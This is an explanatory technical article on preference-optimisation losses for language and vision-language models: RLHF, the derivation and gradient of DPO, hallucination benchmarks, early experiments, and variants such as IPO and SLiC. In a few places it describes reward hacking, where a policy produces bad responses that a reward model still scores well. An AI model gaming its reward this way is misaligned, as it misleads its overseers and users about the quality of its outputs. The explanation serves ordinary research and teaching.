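# Preference optimisation losses for language and multimodal models

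## Background: preference data, reward models and vision-language models

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, with a label for the better one, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the other. In the first widely used method, developers trained a second model to predict the labels, then used reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards responses that the second model scored highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced the second model with DPO, a single loss on the pairs themselves, and many variants followed. Researchers soon applied these losses to models that take images as well as text, which often describe things that are not in the picture.

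### How a language model scores a response

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens written so far. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_i \log \pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})$$

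If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the whole response has probability 0.1 and log-probability −2.30. One pass of the model over the text gives this number, even if the model didn't generate the response. Preference losses for text rely on this because they score responses already in a dataset.

A long response can have a low total log-probability even when each of its tokens is likely. For example, a hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each give a total of −10.5. Most preference losses therefore compare the model with an earlier version of itself on the same response. The model being trained is called the policy, π_θ, with weights θ, and the frozen earlier copy is the reference model, π_ref. The difference log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) is called the log-ratio. A log-ratio of 0.69 means that training has made the response twice as likely.

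The reference model usually comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which developers take a model trained to continue web text and train it further on demonstrations (prompts paired with good responses) by minimising −log π_θ(y|x). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used about 13,000 such prompts for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. Demonstrations are expensive to write and contain no examples of what to avoid.

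### Preference pairs and who labels them

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. In the classic setting, the fine-tuned model produces both responses and a person picks one. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. Their labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That is respectable for a task like this, but a loss that treats every label as certain still fits a good deal of noise.

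The meaning of "preferred" in a dataset depends on the instructions given to annotators. For *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected 10,000 comparisons of answers about images for 3,000 dollars. They told crowdworkers to choose the response with fewer claims unsupported by the image, and to judge by helpfulness only when neither response contained such a claim. If the instructions had put helpfulness first, the same responses would have been used to train a different model.

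According to Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, most of the popular datasets for direct preference training are now made by having a strong AI model, rather than people, rate the outputs of other models.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from pairs, one needs a rule that connects a label to a number. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a score r(x, y), its reward, and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one response to the other:

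$$p(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma(r_w-r_l)=\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}}$$

Here r_w and r_l are the rewards of y_w and y_l, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are 2 and 1, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so labellers should pick y_w about 73% of the time. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same prediction. Adding the same constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, and the derivation of DPO depends on this property.

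The model greatly simplifies people's preferences. It scores responses on a single scale, so it cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If half the labellers strongly favour one response and half strongly favour the other, the best fit gives both the same score, as it would for two equally mediocre responses.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these pieces together in three stages. It starts with supervised fine-tuning. Next comes a reward model r_φ, usually the fine-tuned model with its output layer swapped for one that gives a single number. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the labels under Bradley-Terry:

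$$\mathcal{L}_R=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the preferred response has a reward of 2 and the other has a reward of 1, and 1.31 if the rewards are swapped. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. The models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%, which is roughly how well one labeller's choices predict another's.

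In the last stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, taken over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as their distributions become more different. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model to increase reward.

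Without the penalty, the best policy in theory would give all its probability to the single response with the highest reward. Rafailov and colleagues cite this loss of variety as one reason for the penalty. The other is that the reward model is only accurate on the sort of text it was trained on, and a policy that drifts far enough from that text will produce bad responses that still score well, which is known as reward hacking. Sun and colleagues encountered this problem with images. Their reward model sometimes missed false claims in the policy's responses, so they also gave it human-written captions of each image. They also penalised long responses, because RLHF increased response length and longer responses tended to contain more false claims.

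RLHF is effective but cumbersome. Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the policy has to generate new text throughout training while several other networks are held in memory. Sun and colleagues had four networks (the policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model that predicts future reward), and fitted them on one processor by training small add-on weight matrices instead of the full networks. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to optimise the same objective without a reward model or generating text during training.

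### The three parts of a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image m and a text prompt x and generates a text response. The common design has an image encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns them into vectors. The connector, a small network, converts those vectors to the size and format of the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes them alongside the prompt.

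Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA this way, with a single matrix as the connector. Its successor LLaVA-1.5, a common test bed for preference losses with images, replaces the matrix with a two-layer network, as *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes. LLaVA-1.5's encoder splits a 336-by-336-pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so each image becomes 576 vectors. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL still has the same three parts, with a connector that merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one to save space.

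The probability of a response keeps its form, with the image as one more thing to condition on:

$$\log \pi(y\mid m,x)=\sum_i \log \pi(y_i\mid m,\,x,\,y_{<i})$$

Every formula above therefore also applies with (m, x) in place of x. But the terms in the sum need not depend on m. When the earlier words make the next one easy to guess, a model can give it a high probability whatever the picture shows.

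Liu and colleagues first trained only LLaVA's connector, using 595,000 captioned images. They then trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 longer examples (conversations, descriptions and reasoning questions), keeping the encoder frozen. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the longer examples from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images. Sun and colleagues point out that some of this text does not match its image, so the supervised stage can itself teach a model to make things up.

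### Contrastive losses

LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images with their accompanying text. One network turns an image into a vector and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training takes a batch of N matching pairs, computes the similarity of every image to every text, and raises the N true matches relative to the N² − N false ones. Write u_i for the i-th image vector, v_i for the vector of its text, s for cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) and τ for a positive number, the temperature, that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss for matching images to texts is then

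$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(u_i,v_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s(u_i,v_j)/\tau\big)}$$

CLIP averages this loss with the loss for the reverse task, matching each text to its image among N. The general form, with one true item among N candidates, is called InfoNCE and comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. An encoder that could not distinguish between any of them would have a loss of log N, about 10.4.

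"Contrastive" means just this: the loss falls when the true match scores higher than the false ones, and raising all the scores together changes nothing. With only two candidates the fraction reduces to

$$\sigma\big((s(u_1,v_1)-s(u_1,v_2))/\tau\big)$$

which is Bradley-Terry with similarity over temperature in the place of reward. Similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 at a temperature of 0.07, CLIP's starting value, give the true match a probability of 0.81. The algebra is the same, but the quantities are very different. A similarity between two vectors is not the probability of writing anything, and a model can place an image next to the right caption and still write the wrong one.

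### Hallucination and how benchmarks count it

A hallucination is a statement in a response that the image contradicts or does not support. In an example from Sun and colleagues, LLaVA was asked about the gender of the person riding a motorcycle and answered that it was a woman, although the motorcycle in the picture was parked with nobody on it. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes objects that are wrong or definitely absent from objects whose presence cannot be determined from the image. In *RLHF-V* (2023), Yu, Yao and colleagues had annotators correct about 1,400 model responses, and only 41% of the corrections concerned objects, while 20% concerned positions and 17% concerned numbers. They attribute hallucination to the lack of negative examples in supervised fine-tuning, which is the argument for using preference pairs here.

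The oldest of the common measures is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, built on COCO, a collection of photographs with human labels for 80 kinds of object:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

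Lower is better for both. Four benchmarks recur in work on preference losses:

- **Object HalBench** applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions and gives the share of responses with at least one hallucinated object and the share of object mentions that are hallucinated (lower is better); Yu and colleagues measured 46.3% and 22.6% for LLaVA-1.5.
- **MMHal-Bench**, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open questions about images, and GPT-4 grades each answer against a human-written one (a higher score is better, a lower hallucination rate is better).
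- **AMBER** measures hallucinated objects in free descriptions (lower is better) along with the share of the image's labelled objects that the description covers (higher is better), and adds yes/no questions scored by accuracy and F1 (higher is better).
- **HallusionBench** poses yes/no questions about charts, maps, illusions and other images, many of them in an original and an edited version with different right answers, and scores accuracy (higher is better).

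A model can improve its CHAIR scores by describing less, which is why AMBER's coverage figure is useful. On MMHal-Bench, a single response changes the hallucination rate by a percentage point. Yu and colleagues also found GPT-4 too unreliable at spotting hallucinations there, because the benchmark's annotations leave out much of what is in the images, so they used human judges for the hallucination rate.

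## The DPO loss: derivation, gradient and first results

Most preference losses, for text and for images, are modifications of DPO. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective. They solved for the policy that maximises this objective under a given reward, then rearranged the solution to find the reward for which a given policy is optimal. Putting that reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss on preference pairs that contains only the policy and the reference model.

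### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt x and some reward r(x, y). The KL divergence in the RLHF objective is an average of log-ratios over the policy's responses, so the penalty fits inside the same average as the reward:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Writing r/β as the logarithm of e^(r/β) then collects everything under one logarithm:

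$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because its values over all possible responses don't generally add up to 1. They add up to

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the partition function. Dividing the denominator by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, π*, and leaves a correction behind:

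$$\min_\pi\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)-\log Z(x)\qquad\text{with}\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) depends on the reward and the reference model but not on π, so the choice of policy affects only the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π*.

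To get π*, one takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | π* at β = 10 | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
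| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The best policy hardly differs from the reference model when β is large, and puts most of its probability on the response with the highest reward when β is small. Any response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the best policy, whatever its reward.

None of this was new in 2023. *From r to Q* (2024) calls the formula well known and traces it to work from 2008 and 2018. The formula treats the whole response as one action with one reward, even though a language model generates it token by token.

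The formula was of little direct use for language models because nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible responses of 20 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation.

### Solving for the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

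$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the response's implicit reward, β times its log-ratio. The other term is the same for every response to the prompt. In the example with β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, and log Z(x) is 1.03. Adding log Z(x) to each gives back the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

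By the same equation, any policy π_θ, even one halfway through training, is the best possible policy for the reward β log(π_θ/π_ref). This explains the subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Changing the policy's weights changes the reward it implies, so that reward can be fitted to preference data exactly as a reward model would be, and π_θ is already the policy that maximises it.

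The term β log Z(x) is the highest value that the RLHF objective can reach on the prompt x. It is larger for prompts where the reference model already tends to produce high-reward responses. PPO needs something like it as a baseline, since the gradient estimates are very noisy without one. This is one reason PPO usually uses a separate value model.

### Why the partition function cancels

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Substituting the expression above for each of them gives

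$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log Z(x)\Big)$$

and the two copies of β log Z(x) cancel. What remains needs only the probabilities of two known responses under two models. Replacing the unknown π* with the policy π_θ, and taking the negative log-probability of the labels as one would for a reward model, gives the DPO loss:

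$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

The expression inside σ is the margin, written Δ from here on.

The cancellation depends on one condition: both responses must answer the same input. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) gives this as the reason in half a sentence, and most derivations pass over it just as fast, since in ordinary preference data the condition always holds. "Input" here means everything that comes before the response, including any earlier conversation and, for a vision-language model, the image. If the preferred item came with input x and the rejected one with a different input x′, the difference between their rewards would contain a leftover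 term:

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\log Z(x')$$

Ignoring this term can put two items in the wrong order. With β = 1, response C to the prompt in the table has a true reward of 2 and an implicit reward of 0.97. If every response to a second prompt has a true reward of 3, the best policy on that prompt is the same as the reference model, and every implicit reward is 0. Implicit rewards therefore rank C above every response to the second prompt, even though its true reward is lower. An implicit reward measures how good a response is compared with the alternatives for the same input, so comparing it across inputs is only safe if their partition functions are about equal. Anyone who builds a loss on such a comparison has to deal with the leftover term or give up the claim that the loss follows from the RLHF objective.

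Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version of DPO for rankings of more than two responses. It uses the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best of K responses, then the best of the remaining K − 1, and so on. The partition function cancels from each choice because all the responses answer the same prompt. According to Lambert, practitioners use this version far less than the one for pairs.

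### The gradient and its weight

To see what a training step does, differentiate the loss on one pair. The derivative of −log σ(Δ) with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), which is the same as −σ(−Δ). The reference model is frozen, so the only parts of Δ that change with the weights θ are the policy's two log-probabilities. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

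The difference in the inner brackets is familiar from supervised fine-tuning. Its first part is an ordinary fine-tuning step towards y_w, and its second part is the same kind of step away from y_l. (Readers who check the paper should use the gradient in its main text. A copy in the appendix has the two responses swapped inside σ, which would give the largest weight to pairs that are already in the right order.)

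The new element is the weight σ(−Δ). It lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how well the policy's implicit rewards already order the pair:

| Margin Δ | Loss | Weight σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Pairs in the wrong order get nearly the full step, and pairs that the policy already separates by a wide margin get almost none. The reference model enters the gradient only through the weight, so training without the weight would not depend on the reference model.

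Rafailov and colleagues tried roughly that with their "unlikelihood" baseline, which raises log π_θ(y_w|x) and lowers log π_θ(y_l|x) without any weight. When asked to summarise forum posts, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over. They left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments, and attribute the failure to the unconstrained lowering of likelihoods. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the unweighted loss keeps improving as the rejected response becomes less and less likely, and it does not penalise damage to the rest of the model's language. Under DPO with β = 0.1, the weight falls to about 0.00005 when the gap between the log-ratios reaches 100.

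Even with this weight, the loss can go down while the likelihoods of both responses fall, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios.

### A worked example

Suppose that β = 0.1 and that, partway through training, a pair has these log-probabilities:

| | Policy | Reference model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_w | −40 | −42 | 2 | 0.2 |
| y_l | −45 | −44 | −1 | −0.1 |

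Training has multiplied the probability of the preferred response by about 7.4 and divided that of the rejected one by about 2.7. The margin is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. The implied probability that a labeller picks y_w is σ(0.3) = 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554, and the weight is σ(−0.3) = 0.426.

At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is 0, every pair has a loss of log 2 = 0.693, and every weight is 0.5. When the gap between the log-ratios of y_w and y_l reaches 3, the probability of y_w relative to y_l has grown by a factor of e^3, about 20. But β = 0.1 scales the gap down to 0.3, so the loss falls only to 0.554 and the pair keeps 85% of its original weight.

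The loss depends on the absolute log-probabilities only through the log-ratios. If the reference model had started at −50 for y_w and −44 for y_l, and the policy were now at −48 and −45, the log-ratios would again be 2 and −1, with the same margin, loss and weight. But this policy would still be about 20 times more likely to write the rejected response than the preferred one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue from cases like this that DPO matches RLHF only when the reference model is good enough, but they grant that the optimal RLHF policy may also favour the rejected response. In this example, it does so whenever the true reward gap is below 0.6, because the KL penalty then outweighs the reward.

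### Training, step by step

In practice DPO looks much more like supervised fine-tuning than like reinforcement learning:

1. **Collect the pairs.** Each example stores a prompt and its two labelled responses. Most developers reuse an existing dataset.
2. **Choose the reference model.** This is normally the fine-tuned model that training starts from, and it is the default in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source implementation. If another model wrote the responses and isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use the result as both reference and starting point, so that the data are not too foreign to it.
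3. **Score both responses with the reference model.** This takes two forward passes per pair, one for the prompt with y_w and one for the prompt with y_l, and yields two numbers. The reference model never changes, so one can do this once for the whole dataset and store the results. That way the reference model needn't sit in memory during training, which cuts peak memory use by about half according to Lambert, in *Lecture 6*.
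4. **Score both responses with the policy.** This takes two more forward passes, and training has to repeat them at every step because the policy keeps changing. Without stored reference scores the total is four passes per pair.
5. **Compute the margin and the loss, and update the policy.** The gradient flows only through the policy's two scores.
6. **Watch the implicit rewards.** Hugging Face's implementation logs the average implicit reward of preferred and rejected responses, the average margin, and the share of pairs in the right order. These numbers describe how well the policy fits the labels and say nothing directly about the quality of what it writes.

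At most two networks are in memory during all this, where the RLHF set-up of Sun and colleagues needed four.

By default, Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate of one millionth, reached gradually over the first 150 steps. For summarisation they raised β to 0.5. Lambert recalls that the field took some months after the paper's release in May 2023 to find data and settings that worked, and that "surprisingly low learning rates" were a large part of the solution.

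In the DPO loss, β sets how far apart the log-ratios must move to express a given strength of preference. If labellers pick y_w over y_l 73% of the time, the reward gap under Bradley-Terry is 1, and the loss on that pair is lowest when the log-ratios differ by 1/β. At β = 0.1 this difference is 10, so the probability of y_w relative to y_l has to grow about 22,000-fold. At β = 0.5 the difference is 2 and the factor is 7.4. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model, as it does in the RLHF objective, where β multiplies a KL penalty. A reinforcement learning run can measure the KL divergence as it goes and adjust the penalty. DPO never measures the divergence, because that would require sampling from the policy. As Lambert points out, the dataset and the chosen β fix in advance where the policy should end up.

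### What Theorem 1 guarantees

A reward model can output any number for any response, whereas an implicit reward has to be β times the log-ratio of two probability distributions. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this restriction doesn't rule out any preferences.

Rafailov et al. treat two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences because f(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. They also have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective, because adding f(x) to every reward multiplies the numerator of π* and its partition function by the same factor. Any reward in an equivalence class therefore works equally well for training a policy.

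Theorem 1 then reads as follows. Assume that β > 0 and that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

for some policy π. The proof takes one line. Start with any reward r and subtract β log Z(x). The result is in the same class, because the amount subtracted depends only on the prompt, and by the equation for the reward it equals β log(π*/π_ref). In the three-response example with β = 1 this turns the rewards 0, 1 and 2 into −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97.

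Each class contains exactly one reward of this form. If there were two, their policies would differ by a factor that is the same for every response to a prompt. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so that factor must be 1 and the two rewards are the same. DPO thus removes a reward model's freedom to add a constant for each prompt, but can still represent all the same preferences.

The assumption about the reference model is easy to satisfy, because a language model's output layer gives every token some probability. The premise "for some policy π" is harder to satisfy, because the theorem allows π to be any assignment of probabilities to responses, chosen separately for every prompt. The paper's appendix calls this a "general non-parametric policy class", and *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) likewise gives the closed-form optimum on the condition that the policy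 is flexible enough to count as an arbitrary function. A real language model computes all its probabilities from one set of weights, so changing its response to one prompt changes its responses to others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when no policy the model can represent corresponds to the true reward, what DPO learns depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

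The theorem also covers only what the log-ratio can represent. It does not establish that training on a finite set of pairs finds the right policy, and in 2023 the evidence on that question came from experiments on small models.

### The first experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, summaries and dialogue. The film-review experiment was the most controlled because they knew the true reward. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a 2019 OpenAI model, on IMDb reviews. They then gave it 25,000 review openings, each two to eight tokens long, and had it write four continuations of each. A separate classifier scored how positive each continuation was. The four continuations of each opening form six pairs, or 150,000 pairs in total, and the higher-scoring continuation in each pair was treated as the preferred one.

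They trained DPO with four values of β, PPO with four target levels of KL divergence, and several baselines, for a total of 22 runs. Every 100 steps they measured the average reward from the classifier and the KL divergence from the reference model. Both measurements matter because a method can always get more reward by drifting further from the reference model. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. That version had the same objective as DPO and no reward-model errors, so its lower reward must come from the optimisation. This is good evidence for the derivation, though one simple task and one team's PPO settings can't establish that PPO does worse in general.

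The summarisation experiment used Reddit posts with the "TL;DR" summaries that users write for them. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned copy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The preference labels came from earlier work by Stiennon and colleagues, whose labellers had compared summaries by a different, similarly trained model. GPT-4 compared the new summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of token more random, PPO's win rate fell to about that of the base model, while DPO's fell much less. Fine-tuning only on the preferred summaries did not significantly improve on the starting model.

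A four-point difference depends heavily on the judge, so Rafailov and colleagues also ran a study with about 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects. The volunteers compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's on 150 posts, usually with two people per post, and preferred DPO in 58% of 272 judgments. With 150 posts, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the result favours DPO but barely excludes a tie. The volunteers agreed with each other only 65% of the time. When GPT-4 judged the same match-up, it chose DPO 47% of the time if told to consider only which summary captured the important points better, and 54% if also told to consider concision. The paper's main results use the second wording because it gave verdicts closer to the human ones.

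They also gave both summarisers news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset, a kind of text that neither had seen in preference training. Both lost to the dataset's own summaries in most of GPT-4's comparisons, but DPO kept its lead, winning 36% to PPO's 26% at a temperature of 0 and 31% to 23% at 0.25. This answered an early concern that PPO would generalise better because it also trains on unlabelled prompts.

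The dialogue experiment is weaker as a comparison with PPO. It used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations with human preference labels and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The only PPO model available did no better than the base model, so the experiment used "best of 128" instead, which generates 128 responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. DPO matched or beat this with far less computation during generation. According to GPT-4, it was also the only computationally efficient method whose responses beat the preferred responses in the dataset. But those preferred responses varied in quality. In one example, the question was "what is 7 plus 2" and the preferred response was 11. The DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method", and GPT-4 wrongly judged 11 to be the accurate answer.

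Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. They also noticed a slight drop in dialogue performance late in training and wondered whether it was a form of reward hacking. Developers soon showed that DPO also works on larger models. Zephyr-β, released in October 2023, was the first popular model trained with DPO, and Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron 4 among the later models that used it or a variant. However, he considers the best performance achievable with DPO slightly lower than with reinforcement learning.

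## Variants: changing the loss curve, the reference model or the form of the data

DPO takes the log-ratio of each response, subtracts one from the other, and passes the difference through −log σ. Each of these parts has its replacements. Write h for the gap between the two log-ratios, so that the margin Δ is βh. In *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal put many of the pairwise losses into one form, which they take from earlier work:

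$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[f(\rho,\beta)\big]$$

Here ρ is the quantity that compares the two responses, and f is the curve that maps ρ to a loss. The average log-probability per token is ℓ(y) = log π_θ(y|x) / |y|, where |y| is the response's length.

| Loss | What it compares (ρ) | Curve (f) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | h | −log σ(βρ) |
| IPO | h | (ρ − 1/(2β))² |
| SLiC | log π_θ(y_w) − log π_θ(y_l) | max(0, δ − ρ) |
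| CPO | log π_θ(y_w) − log π_θ(y_l) | −log σ(βρ) |
| SimPO | ℓ(y_w) − ℓ(y_l) | −log σ(βρ − γ) |
| ORPO | log-odds of y_w − log-odds of y_l | −log σ(ρ) |

SLiC, CPO and ORPO also add a supervised fine-tuning term, which the table leaves out. KTO and NCA don't fit the form, because they score each response separately.

### The curve applied to the gap

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin between y_w and y_l grows, but it never reaches zero. The best margin for a pair depends on the share of labellers who prefer y_w. It is 4.6 when 99% prefer y_w, but when all of them do, there is no best margin, because a larger one always lowers the loss. In that case β no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model, since the optimum gives y_l a probability of zero whatever the value of β.

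Most preference datasets contain a single label per pair, so every preference in the data is unanimous, even though truly unanimous preferences may be rare. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe DPO as prone to overfitting for this reason. They add that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training. The problem is milder in practice than in theory, because the weight on a pair is already close to zero at a margin of 3 and most developers stop training after about one epoch.

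Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives the gap a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

The target comes from a different objective. IPO maximises the probability that people prefer the policy's response, minus the usual KL penalty, with no Bradley-Terry reward in between. A probability can't exceed 1, so it can't justify an infinite gap. The solution has the same form as π* in DPO, with that probability in the place of the reward, so the gap between two responses should be the difference between their probabilities divided by β. A single label is a noisy estimate of this. Read in the order (y_w, y_l), the pair has the label 1 and asks for a gap of 1/β. Read in the order (y_l, y_w), it has the label 0 and asks for a gap of 0. The sum of the two squared errors is

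$$\Big(h-\frac{1}{\beta}\Big)^2+h^2=2\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\text{constant}$$

which explains the factor of one half. (Raheja and Pochhi print a target equivalent to h = 1/β. This doubles the gap for a given β, so values of β don't carry over from their formula.)

With β = 0.1 the target is 5, which means y_w should become about 148 times more likely relative to y_l than under the reference model. Beyond that point the loss rises again, so training narrows the gap between the two responses. The drawback is that every pair has the same target, however much better y_w is. DPO can't distinguish these cases from single labels either, but it doesn't penalise a policy for separating an easy pair by a wide margin.

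Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge, which is a straight line down to zero and flat afterwards. Its version for human feedback, as given by Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC}}=\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$$

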